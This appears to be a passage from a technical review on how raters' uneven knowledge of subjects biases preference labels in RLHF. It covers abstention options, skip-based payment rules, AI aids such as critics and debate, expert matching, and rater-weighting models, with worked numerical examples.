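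This evidence is indirect, because everyone saw the same three facts about both patients and the difficulty was moral, but it shows that abstainers can lean toward one option. Dropping their answers loses information if the lean reflects something they noticed about the patients or the texts, but removes a bias if it comes only from familiarity. We can't tell which from the forced choices, because they look the same in both cases.

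### Who is left to vote?

Suppose 100 nurses compare two equally good dose calculations, A by proportion and B by a chain of units. Eighty know only proportions and choose A 65 percent of the time. The other 20 know both methods and split evenly. If all 100 must choose, A gets 52 votes from the first group and 10 from the second, or 62 percent. If the 80 abstain, A gets 10 of the remaining 20 votes, which is the correct 50 percent.

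However, abstention substantially reduces error only when there are enough informed raters. With abstention, a share based on 20 votes is typically off by about 11 percentage points through chance alone, while the forced-choice result is typically off by about 13, mostly because of its bias. With 1,000 nurses in the same proportions, the typical error is 3.5 points with abstention and about 12 with forced choice.

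The informed raters may also be unusual, because nurses who have learned a second method may have done so because they like it. If the 20 choose B 70 percent of the time, A gets only 30 percent under abstention, which is further from the truth than the forced-choice result. A reward model fitted to the first set of forced choices would put A ahead by 0.49 points, while one fitted to these 20 votes would put B ahead by 0.85.

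| Treatment of the 80 nurses | A's share if the other 20 split evenly | A's share if the other 20 favor B |
|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 62% | 58% |
| Half a vote for each answer | 50% | 46% |
| Left out | 50% | 30% |

Half votes do well in the table only because the two answers are equally good. They pull every result toward 50 percent, so they would also hide a real difference.

Abstention can change which items stay in a dataset as well as which raters do. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a test of language models in Urdu, had two people check the answer to each question and dropped the question if either was unsure. If each person is independently unsure about 5 percent of the questions on a well-known subject and 30 percent on an obscure one, this rule removes about 10 percent of the questions on the well-known subject and 51 percent on the obscure one. In a test, reliable answers may justify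 that loss. If developers used the same rule for preference labels, the reward model would learn least about the subjects that are least familiar to raters.

Filtering labels for agreement is a sensible protection against careless raters, but it can also remove informed ones. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels that agreed most with one another. Suppose four nurses know only the method in the first response and mildly prefer that response, while a fifth knows both methods, notices a serious mistake in the first response and strongly prefers the second. The filter would drop her label as it would a careless rater's, because it selects only for agreement.

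A developer can collect choices from raters who would otherwise abstain and decide later whether to use them. The form could ask every nurse which answer she would pick and, separately, how well she knows each method. It could also let her score only one response. Command A's raters score each response from 1 to 5 before they state a preference, so a similar form could keep the nurse's judgment of the wound-care text even if she left the bridge text unscored.

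### Do people know when to abstain?

Survey researchers have long debated whether a "no opinion" option removes meaningless answers or gives people an easy way out. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) analyzed nine experiments in three household surveys. People chose the option more often when they had less education, put little effort into the survey, or were answering a question that came late. Leaving the option out did not make people's answers less consistent over time. Krosnick and colleagues concluded that the option may not improve the data and can prevent researchers from measuring real opinions.

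In a labeling project, then, some abstentions may come from tiredness. If the nurse abstains on far more pairs at the end of a long session than at the start, her knowledge probably hasn't changed. But Krosnick and colleagues studied opinions, not judgments of quality, and a rater can be consistent without knowing the subject.

People can also fail to notice that they lack knowledge. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people how well they knew various financial terms, some of which were invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after controlling for their actual knowledge. Warning people that some terms were invented did not remove this relationship. In another experiment, making people feel more knowledgeable about geography led them to claim familiarity with places that don't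 exist.

If raters behave like this, abstention removes modest raters but keeps overconfident ones. In the example with 100 nurses, suppose 30 of the 80 wrongly believe they know both methods and so don't abstain. They still choose A 65 percent of the time. If the 20 informed nurses split evenly, A gets 59 percent of the votes, only slightly less than the 62 percent it got with forced choice. A developer could look for such raters by asking them about several calculation methods, including one that doesn't exist.

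AI judges may not recognize when to abstain either. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on bundles of items whose order did not follow from the preferences they had been given. The models often ranked the bundles anyway, usually by which one contained the highest-ranked item. The wording of a question could also change how they handled a tie. The tests used formal puzzles rather than texts on unfamiliar subjects, but the results suggest that adding a "cannot judge" option may not be enough.

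### Paying raters to skip

Workers paid only for the labels they give have a reason to guess. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, analyzed when letting them answer "unsure" saves money, even though the developer must pay for that answer too. They found that the option helps most when workers differ a lot in ability and the confident ones tend to be more able.

For example, suppose 20 percent of workers are right 90 percent of the time and the rest are right 52.5 percent of the time, for an average of 60 percent. If everyone answers, it takes a majority vote of about 65 workers to reach 95 percent accuracy. If only the more accurate workers answer, three votes are enough, and the developer has to ask about 15 people to get them. But if the workers who answer are instead the 20 percent who feel confident, and they are right only 55 percent of the time, the developer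 needs about 270 votes and has to ask more than 1,300 people.

Ding and Zhou's experiments used simulated workers, so they couldn't test whether real people's confidence follows their ability. Their theory also assumes that the average worker is right more than half the time. Shrinkage can violate this assumption, for example when 57.4 percent of nurses choose a wound-care text over a better text about bridges.

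One proposal is to pay workers a fixed amount for answering "unsure" and a larger amount for an answer that agrees with the majority. This doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. But if most nurses favor the calculation by proportion, a nurse who notices a mistake in it earns more by choosing it anyway.

In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) propose a payment rule that depends on correct answers instead. The developer hides some questions with known answers among the others and chooses a confidence threshold, T, below which workers should skip. A worker's pay starts at a set amount. Each correct answer to a hidden question multiplies it by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero. In their example, pay starts at 10 cents, T is one half, and there are three hidden questions, so pay can double three times, to 80 cents.

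A threshold of one half is useless for pairwise comparisons, because a rater who guesses is right half the time. Suppose the developer sets T at 0.75 and the pay starts at 27 cents. Each correct answer multiplies the pay by 4/3, so three correct answers raise it to 36, 48 and then 64 cents. If the nurse is 60 percent sure about a pair, she should skip it, because answering multiplies her expected pay by 0.6 × 4/3 = 0.8. If she is 90 percent sure, she should answer, because that multiplies her expected pay by 1.2.

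The rule also discourages guessing. Someone who guesses on all three hidden questions earns 8 cents on average, while someone who skips them all earns 27. If each correct answer instead added an equal amount, up to the same maximum of 64 cents, the guesser would average 32 cents. Shah and Zhou prove that theirs is the only rule that makes honest skipping the best strategy and pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers to the hidden questions are all wrong.

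Shah and Zhou tested the skipping rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, such as labeling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers received a fixed amount per correct answer, 35 worked under the skipping rule and 35 worked under a version that also asked for their confidence. Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted. When Shah and Zhou took majority votes in the five multiple-choice tasks, the skipping rule usually led to fewer errors there too, often half as many or less, at a similar or lower cost. They call these results preliminary because workers who see a payment rule only briefly may not fully understand it.

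Preference comparisons often have no known correct answer. A developer could create one that does by planting a mistake in one of two otherwise similar dose calculations, but not for a question such as which of two explanations is clearer. The rule also depends on workers' confidence, and an overconfident nurse will answer when she should skip, at least until she loses her pay and learns to be more careful.

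A nurse who skips whenever she is unsure can still leave the most biased labels in the data. Suppose her confidence follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with a ρ of 0.9 for wound care and 0.3 for bridges. If both texts have a quality of 1, she estimates them at 0.9 and 0.3, so she is 65 percent sure that the wound-care text is better, and skips. If both have a quality of 2, her estimates are 1.8 and 0.6, so she is 77 percent sure, and answers. Her rule therefore keeps the pair on which her knowledge gap shifted her judgment more.

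Keeping only strong preferences can fail in the same way. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs in which raters had found one response "much better", because people were less consistent about slight preferences. This removes close calls, but a nurse can still have a strong preference because she understands only one of the texts.

### Giving raters the missing information

Instead of discarding the rater's label, a developer could find out what she doesn't know and try to supply it. *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (2023) asked 11 people with advanced degrees in computer science to read abstracts from other fields. The participants rated their familiarity with each technical term from 1 ("you have never heard of this term") to 5, and marked whether they needed a definition, some background or an example. A labeling form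 could include the same questions about the main terms in each response. The answers would show how familiar the rater is with each item and what help to offer her.

Extra information can improve the nurse's judgment or merely persuade her. Suppose engineers' notes raise her ρ for bridge texts from 0.3 to 0.7. She then picks the wound-care text 55 percent of the time instead of 64.6 when both texts have a quality of 1, and 45 percent instead of 35.4 when both have a quality of −1. Suppose instead that the notes only make bridge texts sound impressive, adding 0.4 points to her estimate regardless of quality. She again picks the wound-care text 55 percent of the time when both texts are good, so the notes seem to work just as well. But when both are bad, she picks it only 27 percent of the time, which is worse than the 35.4 percent without notes. A developer therefore has to test an aid on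 bad texts as well as good ones.

Notes about only one of the texts could also overcorrect, since Moore and Small found that information about the less-known side slightly reversed the usual effect.

The simplest aid is a search engine. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to check claims online but did not allow them to use language models. They did not compare labels made with and without searching, so their dataset can't show how much searching helped.

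In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of such aids on fact-checking by comparing search results with a language model's explanations. People were about equally accurate with either and worked faster with the explanations, but they relied on the explanations too much when these were wrong. Showing arguments for and against each claim reduced this problem, but it didn't make people significantly more accurate than search results did.

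*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) found a similar pattern when people checked facts in AI outputs with the help of an AI assistant. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. This favors showing the nurse the relevant page of an engineering handbook over telling her that the bridge text is correct. She may not understand the page, though, and both studies were about single facts rather than the overall quality of two texts.

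AI critiques, which point out possible faults in a response, can help with longer work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), models trained to criticize code found more bugs than paid human reviewers. They also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they didn't accept everything it wrote. But these reviewers could read code, whereas a nurse who receives a list of ten supposed faults in a bridge text can't tell which are real, and may mark the text down just because the list is long.

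The rater can also have two AI systems argue for opposite answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about stories they couldn't read. They were right 88 percent of the time after following a debate between two models that had the text, compared with 60 percent without any help. The debaters could support their arguments with verified quotations, which a judge could check without having read the story. This is harder with a bridge, because the nurse may not know whether a correctly quoted formula applies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser.

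The most direct way to test whether an aid informs raters or just persuades them is to give some raters an aid that is wrong. Sun, Chow and colleagues did this with language models instead of people. They gave models the same 1,000 questions with no added material, with material pointing to the right answer, with material pointing to a wrong answer and with irrelevant material. GPT-5.5 was right 96.0 percent of the time with no added material, 98.5 percent with correct material and 86.1 percent with misleading material. Seed 1.8, a model from ByteDance, was right 93.3, 98.1 and 56.7 percent of the time in the same three conditions. Correct material couldn't improve accuracy much because the models already knew most of the answers, so the experiment is better evidence of the harm from bad aids than of the benefit of good ones.

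Warning two smaller models that the added material might be unreliable made them better at resisting misleading material, but less accurate in other conditions. A similar warning might lead the nurse to ignore good notes along with bad ones. To test how nurses use notes, researchers could first measure how well they know each of two dose calculation methods, then give them correct, misleading or no notes on each calculation. If the notes inform them, the nurses should resist the misleading ones at least some of the time and accept the correct ones. If they follow both equally, the labels reflect the note writer's opinion.

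## Does it help to send comparisons to raters who know the subject?

A developer can send the comparison to the engineer instead of giving the nurse an engineer's notes. This can help a lot if both texts are about bridges. If one bridge text is better by a point, the nurse, with a ρ of 0.3, picks it 57 percent of the time, and an engineer with a ρ of 0.9 picks it 71 percent of the time. The developer needs about 120 nurses but only 13 engineers for a majority vote to be right 95 percent of the time. But if one text is about bridges and the other is about wound care, switching to the engineer only replaces the nurse's bias with the opposite one.

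### Matching raters to pairs

Daniels-Koch and Freedman were the first to study the problem of choosing raters for RLHF. In their model, a rater's β falls along a bell curve as a pair gets further from the rater's specialty, so no rater has a high β on a pair that spans two specialties.

They tested the model on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four simulated teachers compared short clips of the system's behavior, and PEBBLE, an existing RLHF algorithm, learned a reward from their labels. A random teacher labeled each pair in the basic version, while the teacher with the highest β for the pair labeled it in the others. The table gives the final reward averaged over five runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

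| Teacher | Pairs | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reward models disagree about them | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert | Reward models disagree about them | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert | Clips are similar | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert | Both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Choosing the most expert teacher clearly helped on the walking task, where the gain of 631 points is almost seven times its standard error. On the balancing task, the gain of 360 points is only 1.7 times its standard error, so we can't be sure of it from five runs.

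Daniels-Koch and Freedman also tried pairing similar clips, which avoids pairs that no teacher can judge. The average reward rose slightly on the walking task and fell on the balancing task, but both changes were small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers suspect that teachers often have little to report when two clips are nearly identical. Choosing similar pairs on which the reward models' predictions differed gave a slightly higher average reward on both tasks than choosing pairs by that difference alone, but these gains could also be due to chance.

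The main limitation is that Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the algorithm every teacher's true β for every pair. They point out that nobody could do this with real people, and their first attempts to estimate expertise suggested that doing so would be hard. Their teachers also made only random errors, so the experiment shows that choosing experts can reduce noise, but not whether it reduces bias.

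If raters shrink their estimates, the best rater for a cross-subject comparison may be someone who knows both subjects equally well, rather than a specialist in one. Suppose a science journalist has a ρ of 0.5 for both wound care and bridges. When one text is better by a point, the journalist picks it 62 percent of the time, whichever subject it is about. With texts of quality 1 and 2, the nurse picks the better one 82 percent of the time if it is about wound care and 43 percent if it is about bridges. The journalist is no more accurate than the nurse on average, but has no bias toward either subject. A single β for each pair can't represent this difference.

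### Finding out who the experts are

Later researchers tried other rules for choosing a rater and ways to estimate each rater's β from labels before choosing begins. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023), the algorithm picks the teacher whose next answer should bring the reward model closest to the truth. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, also considered when to ask anyone at all. In their main example, a system recommends conference papers to a student. Each day it either recommends a conference or asks one of three simulated professors which of two types of paper is more relevant, in which case the student reads nothing that day.

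Over 20 such problems, the version that chose its professor earned more than the version that got a random one, which usually failed to find the best conference. However, the three professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first guesses, and the second is right only 52 percent of the time even about the largest difference in the example. Choosing is bound to help when two of the three professors are nearly useless, and raters in a real pool would probably differ less. Freedman and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated vaccine trial, but the "teachers" there were COVID-19 tests of different accuracy.

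Freedman and colleagues gave the system each professor's β, which is the same for all types of paper, so their model doesn't cover the nurse who knows one subject but not another. They also show how a developer who doesn't know β can first estimate it by having every teacher judge the same pair many times. If one teacher picks the better item 73 percent of the time and another 95 percent, the Bradley-Terry formula converts these figures to 1.0 and 2.9, so the second teacher's β is about three times the first's. In simulations with two teachers, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25 on a scale where the better teacher has a β of 1.

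When a rater knows one item better than the other, this procedure can make bias look like reliability. Suppose the shared pair is a wound-care text of quality 2 and a bridge text of quality 1. A fully informed rater picks the wound-care text 73 percent of the time. The nurse estimates the texts at 1.8 and 0.3 and picks the wound-care text 82 percent of the time, so her estimated β is 1.5 times the informed rater's. If the qualities are swapped, she picks the better text only 43 percent of the time and her estimated β is negative. Test pairs for measuring expertise should therefore contain items the rater knows equally well.

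*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) lets β depend on the subject of the prompt as well as on the rater. At each step, its algorithm chooses the combination of pair and rater whose label would add the most information about the reward, given the labels already collected. This choice also depends on each rater's β for each subject, which the developer has to know or estimate beforehand.

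They prove that the most reliable rater is not always the most informative one. A rater with a β of 5 picks the better text more than 99 percent of the time whether it is better by 1 point or by 3, so the labels reveal the order but hardly anything about the size of the gap. A rater with a β of 1 picks it 73 percent of the time in the first case and 95 percent in the second. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the information in a label depends on the rater through

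β² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the rater picks the better text. For a gap of 1 point, this comes to 0.20 when β is 1, peaks at 0.44 when β is about 2.4, and falls to 0.17 when β is 5. For a gap of 0.1, it is 0.25 when β is 1 and 5.9 when β is 5. Very reliable raters are therefore worth most on close calls.

Liu and colleagues conclude that questions about law shouldn't go only to lawyers, because people from other fields can add valuable insights. The theorem supports the narrower claim that a less reliable rater's error rate adds useful information, but only if the errors are random and the developer knows the rater's β. If laypeople all prefer the legal answer written in plain language, their labels will give a wrong estimate of the gap.

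### A test on labels from real people

Liu and colleagues also tested their algorithm on PRISM, the dataset in which people scored responses from language models. They turned the scores into 42,306 comparisons, sorted the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each group on each topic. The algorithm could use up to 5,000 labels to fit a reward model. To evaluate the model, they had it choose among the two to four responses a person had scored, and recorded the person's score for its choice.

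When the algorithm chose 50 labels at a time, the reward model's choices had an average score of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 when both pairs and raters were random. With 100 labels at a time, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3. Choosing only the raters and leaving the pairs random raised the random average by 0.6 points with batches of 50 and lowered it by 0.2 with batches of 100. Batch size should make little difference to a random choice, yet the random average changed by 0.6 points between the two settings, as much as the best gain from choosing only the raters. This test therefore gives little reason to think that choosing raters helps by itself.

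The test also provides little evidence about expertise. Liu and colleagues inferred β from how well a group's choices fitted the model, and set its scale by assuming that all 14 groups were equally reliable on one of the topics. Nobody measured what the raters knew. The quality scores also came from users, so a reward model that had learned to prefer familiar answers could still have done well. Both responses always answered the same prompt, so the test included no cross-subject comparisons.

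Experts are easier to identify when the developer can check the results of their advice. Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making*, consider a group of doctors who recommend treatments for a series of patients. The algorithm receives the outcome for each treated patient. It divides the patients by features such as the type of symptom, and keeps a division if separate rules for combining the doctors' advice would have worked better than one rule for all patients. A heart specialist can thus get more influence over the treatment of heart patients without the hospital deciding this in advance. The same approach might work for dose calculations, which have correct answers, but not for judging which explanation is clearer.

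### Specialist pools

Developers mostly choose raters by their qualifications. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues divided the work among more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters of science and mathematics responses needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed work experience as software engineers, and raters of responses in other languages had to be fluent in them. These specialists labeled 54 percent of the pairs, and a general pool labeled the rest.

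Agreement between raters was almost the same in the science, code and general pools, at 0.89 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This doesn't rule out an advantage for specialists, because the pools labeled different prompts and Wang and colleagues calculated agreement after removing the labels that differed most from the rest.

They also trained separate reward models on the labels from each pool. The model trained on 4,918 science pairs was right 78.4 percent of the time on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, and the one trained on 18,638 general pairs was right 77.1 percent of the time. On a second test, JudgeBench, the science model did slightly worse, with 68.9 percent against 69.7. The science model did about as well overall with roughly a quarter of the data, which could be due to the raters' expertise or to the prompts.

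Surprisingly, a reward model trained only on the software engineers' labels was worse at judging code than the one trained only on the science labels. It scored 65.5 percent against 68.5 percent on RM-Bench, and 54.8 percent against 66.7 percent on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues think this is because the tests count only whether the code is correct, while the engineers were told to consider comments and coding style as well.

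The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar system, which automatically assigns responses to specialized raters by type of task, and credits it with large improvements in speed and quality. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) team, who did some of the labeling themselves, found language models with search and other tools far more efficient than people. For some tasks, they found such models the only practical option unless a developer pays for experts. Wang and colleagues, however, knew of no evidence on how well a language model acting as a specialist compares with a real one, and they noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists.

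Developers can also divide the labeling between people and AI. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how good a reward model would be if people labeled some pairs and a language model labeled the others. Their router then picks the division predicted to produce the best reward model. They trained the prediction model on about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, each labeled by both people and a language model. They report that the mixed labels produced better reward models than labels from either source alone, and that the method also worked on three other datasets in simulations.

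Human labels helped most with prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex aims. So the router learned when human labels are useful in general, without accounting for what each rater knows. It could send a text about bridges to a human rater, and that rater could still be the nurse.

None of this work compares specialists and generalists in a controlled way. A developer could do that by randomly assigning the same pairs to both groups, with mistakes planted in some of the responses. The Danish data on grant review offer only indirect evidence that specialists would do better, and the reviewers were not assigned at random.

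### Scores without a common scale

Suppose that assignment works perfectly, so that nurses compare only wound-care texts and engineers compare only bridge texts. Then nobody has to judge an unfamiliar item, but nobody compares a wound-care text with a bridge text either. If three wound-care texts have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and three bridge texts have scores of 1, 0 and −1, the developer can add 10 to every bridge score without changing the prediction for any of the raters' comparisons. The developer therefore can't tell from the labels whether the best bridge text is better or worse than the best wound-care text. That would require a comparison across subjects, or a chain of them.

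A reward model will still score every text, because one network handles both subjects. The gap in scores between the subjects then depends on how the network happens to generalize from features the texts share, such as length or layout.

A one-point difference in score may also represent different amounts of quality in different subjects. If engineers have a β of 2 and nurses a β of 1, the same difference in quality produces a score difference twice as large for bridge texts as for the nurses' texts. The developer can't correct this from the labels alone, because reliable engineers comparing texts that are close in quality make the same choices as less reliable engineers comparing texts that are further apart.

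This problem matters most when a developer filters a dataset that covers many subjects, but it can also affect an ordinary prompt with two good methods of answering it. Suppose each nurse compares only dose calculations that use the method she learned, whether that is proportions or the other method. The labels then don't show which method's answers deserve the higher score, yet the language model has to use one of the methods every time it calculates a dose. The obvious solution is to find nurses who know both methods, which is easier than finding people who know both wound care and bridges.

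A single comparison across subjects, repeated often enough, would determine the gap between the two sets of scores, but any bias in that comparison would shift one whole set relative to the other. If nurses compare a wound-care text with a bridge text and both have a quality of 1, the fitted scores put the bridge text 0.6 points too low. Every other bridge text is then also 0.6 points too low relative to the wound-care texts, however carefully the engineers ranked them. A developer can reduce this error by choosing connecting texts that are about as good as raters expect, because the bias from shrinkage is zero when the average quality of the pair equals μ. Using equal numbers of nurses and engineers also helps, since their biases are in opposite directions. Neither precaution removes an offset that both groups share.

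### Rating items against shared references

Another remedy is to have specialists rate each item separately against reference items that all of them can judge. If nurses and engineers know cooking equally well, for example, the references could be a few recipes. A nurse judges whether a wound-care text serves its purpose better than a given recipe does, and an engineer does the same for a bridge text. The developer then compares the two texts by how each rated against the recipe, so no rater has to assess a subject they don't know.

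Suppose all raters have a ρ of 0.9 for cooking and for their own subject, and the recipe has a quality of 1. A wound-care text of quality 1 then ties with the recipe, and a bridge text of quality 2 beats the recipe by 0.9 points. This puts the bridge text 0.9 points ahead of the wound-care text, close to the true difference of 1. When the nurse compared the two texts directly, she put the wound-care text ahead by 0.3 points.

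Comparing the texts indirectly takes more labels. If 100 nurses compare a wound-care text with an equally good recipe, the resulting score difference has a standard error of 0.2 points. If 100 engineers do the same with a text from their field, the standard error of the difference between the two texts is about 0.28 points. The developer needs 800 raters from each field to reduce it to 0.1, but can spread their comparisons over several texts from each subject, because they only have to locate each subject's scale once.

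The main weakness is that some specialists are stricter than others. Suppose the nurses take 0.5 points off wound-care texts for flaws they would overlook elsewhere, as the grant reviewers may have done in their own fields, while the engineers take only 0.1 points off bridge texts. Two equally good texts then end up 0.4 points apart, and the reward model predicts that people will prefer the bridge text 60 percent of the time. There would be no error if both groups were equally strict, for example if each took off 0.5 points.

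Raters may also use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one company managed the raters for the general, science and code pairs, whose most common answers were that one response was clearly better. A second company managed the raters for other languages, who more often gave slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, although the prompts in other languages may also have been easier and the responses closer in quality. A developer who merged these ratings could mistake the effect of a company's training for a difference between languages.

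The reference items can help measure how strict raters are. If nurses give the same recipes lower ratings than engineers do, the developer can add the difference to the nurses' other ratings. This works if the nurses are strict about everything, but not if they are strict only about wound care, because they would then rate the recipes like anyone else. The medical school experiment suggests that raters can be stricter about their own subject, since the same reviewers scored proposals lower when the topic was closer to their own research.

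To detect whether one group of raters is stricter than another, the developer needs texts from each subject whose quality is known on a common scale. A few people who know both subjects could rate some texts from each. Alternatively, the developer could give each group a sound text and a copy with a planted mistake, and see how many points they take off for the mistake. If nurses take off two points and engineers one, the developer could rescale the ratings to match. Rescaling works only if the two mistakes are equally serious, so somebody still has to compare a wrong instruction about a wound with a wrong figure for the load on a beam. Nobody seems to have tried either method on preference labels.

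## Can the bias be removed by weighting or adjusting the labels?

After collecting the labels, a developer can still decide how to use each one. Weighting makes the labels of less reliable raters count for less. Adjustment estimates how much a rater's familiarity with an item shifted their choice and subtracts that amount.

### One number per rater

In 1979, long before RLHF, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's error rate when nobody knows the correct answers. A simple version starts from the majority's answer to each question and counts how often each rater disagrees with it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. If errors are independent, a rater who is right 90 percent of the time can outvote five who are right 60 percent of the time.

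Crowd-BT, a model from 2013, applies the same idea to pairwise comparisons. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, give its formula:

P(A preferred to B) = η · f(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η) · f(r_B − r_A)

Here f is the Bradley-Terry formula, and each rater has an η between 0 and 1. If A is better by one point, a rater with an η of 1 picks it 73 percent of the time, one with an η of 0.8 picks it 64 percent of the time, and one with an η of 0.5 chooses at random.

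Bugakova and colleagues point out that Crowd-BT can't identify a biased rater. Someone who always picks the text on the left is right about half the time, so the model sets η near 0.5 and gives that person's labels almost no weight. This does little harm because the labels were worthless anyway. The nurse is a harder case because she is good at comparing two wound-care texts. Her η is therefore high, and Crowd-BT gives her labels just as much weight when she compares a wound-care text with one about bridges.

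Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, brought this kind of weighting into the training of language models. Their method learns the model and each annotator's expertise, e, at the same time:

P(label) = e · P_model(label) + (1 − e) / K

K is the number of possible labels. When e is 1, the annotator labels as the model predicts, and when e is 0, the annotator picks a label at random. On three sets of texts classified by crowdworkers of very different quality, REALM beat every alternative in all 12 configurations, and it beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. This probably overstates the usual benefit, because Ghiasvand and colleagues trained only on data from the annotators who agreed most and least with the correct labels. The evidence is also indirect, because the annotators classified single texts rather than comparing them.

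The basic version of REALM gives each annotator a single number, so it can't represent someone who knows only one of two subjects. An extended version learns a number for each annotator on each task, so a nurse could have a high number for wound care and a low one for bridges. But a comparison of a text on one subject with a text on the other belongs to neither task. Even with a third number for mixed pairs, the formula would predict a 50-50 split whenever the model scores the two texts equally.

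REALM's gains persisted in simulations where each annotator consistently made the same kind of mistake. But the kind of mistake differed between annotators, whereas nurses who all know the same subject would tend to make the same mistakes.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the score difference by a trust value for each rater. This value can be negative, which reverses the labels of a rater who consistently prefers the worse option. Because flipping the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged, the method has to assume that most raters are reliable to tell which direction is right. When that was true, it found the right direction in about 99 percent of simulated settings. But a single trust value can't describe a nurse who is right about most pairs but tends to prefer the worse option when a pair combines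 two subjects.

The same approach works for AI judges. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) estimates a reliability for each judge and warns that treating all judges as equally reliable can make a ranking "more confidently wrong" as more data is collected. Estimating reliability separately fixes this if some judges are noisier than others, but not if they all share a preference.

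### Reliability that depends on background or subject

Newer models let reliability vary with the circumstances. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict it from the rater's background:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−σ(x)·(r_A − r_B))

x stands for facts about the rater, such as age and education, and σ(x) takes the place of β. The method estimates σ and the scores together, by improving one while holding the other fixed and then switching.

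Liu and colleagues fitted this model to comparisons from PRISM. Raters who were somewhat familiar with language models had a σ about 0.20 higher than the baseline group. Fluent English added only 0.009, although the estimate was precise enough to exclude zero. Raters aged 55 to 64 had a σ 0.28 higher than the baseline age group.

These figures are real measurements on preference labels, but we can learn little from them about knowledge asymmetry. A rater can be familiar with language models without knowing the subject of an answer. As in the earlier PRISM test, reliability here means only that a rater's choices fit the model, so older raters may score as more reliable just because their tastes are more typical. σ also depends only on the rater's background, so the nurse has the same σ for answers about wound care and about bridges.

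Other models let reliability depend on the subject as well as the rater, as in the earlier work on choosing raters before labeling. Hosseini and colleagues describe one by Czempin and colleagues (2025), which learns from the labels how a rater's expertise varies with the situation and uses a small set of trusted labels to decide which version of the model to keep. This suits a nurse who compares wound-care texts one day and bridge texts the next, but a pair with one text on each subject still gets a single reliability estimate.

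### Lowering β when a choice looks biased

Instead of rating the rater, a developer can rate each choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask an AI judge how likely it is that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, then set β for that label:

β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − D))

D is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1. θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. For the larger of the two datasets, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a choice with a D of 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 gets a β of 0.05.

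The first dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions on eight biases. The second, CogBias, comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), which presents 30,000 tests of 30 biases. Horter and colleagues left out stereotyping, which they consider a social bias. They turned each question into a pair of answers, one correct and one reflecting the bias, and simulated four labels for each pair, three for the biased answer and one for the correct answer.

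With a fixed β of 1, the best fit to three biased labels and one correct label puts the biased answer ahead by 1.1 points. If the biased labels instead get a β of 0.05 and the correct label gets a β of 0.95, the best fit puts the correct answer ahead by about 2.6 points. The table shows how often a language model gave the correct answer after training on each version of the labels.

| Training | CogBias | BRU |
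|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Fixed β of 1 | about 2% | about 10% |
| β set by the AI judge | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Other fixed values of β did no better than 1, and neither did random values. The gain over the untrained model on BRU could be due to chance, because the test had only 21 questions, but the gain on CogBias is far too large to be explained by chance.

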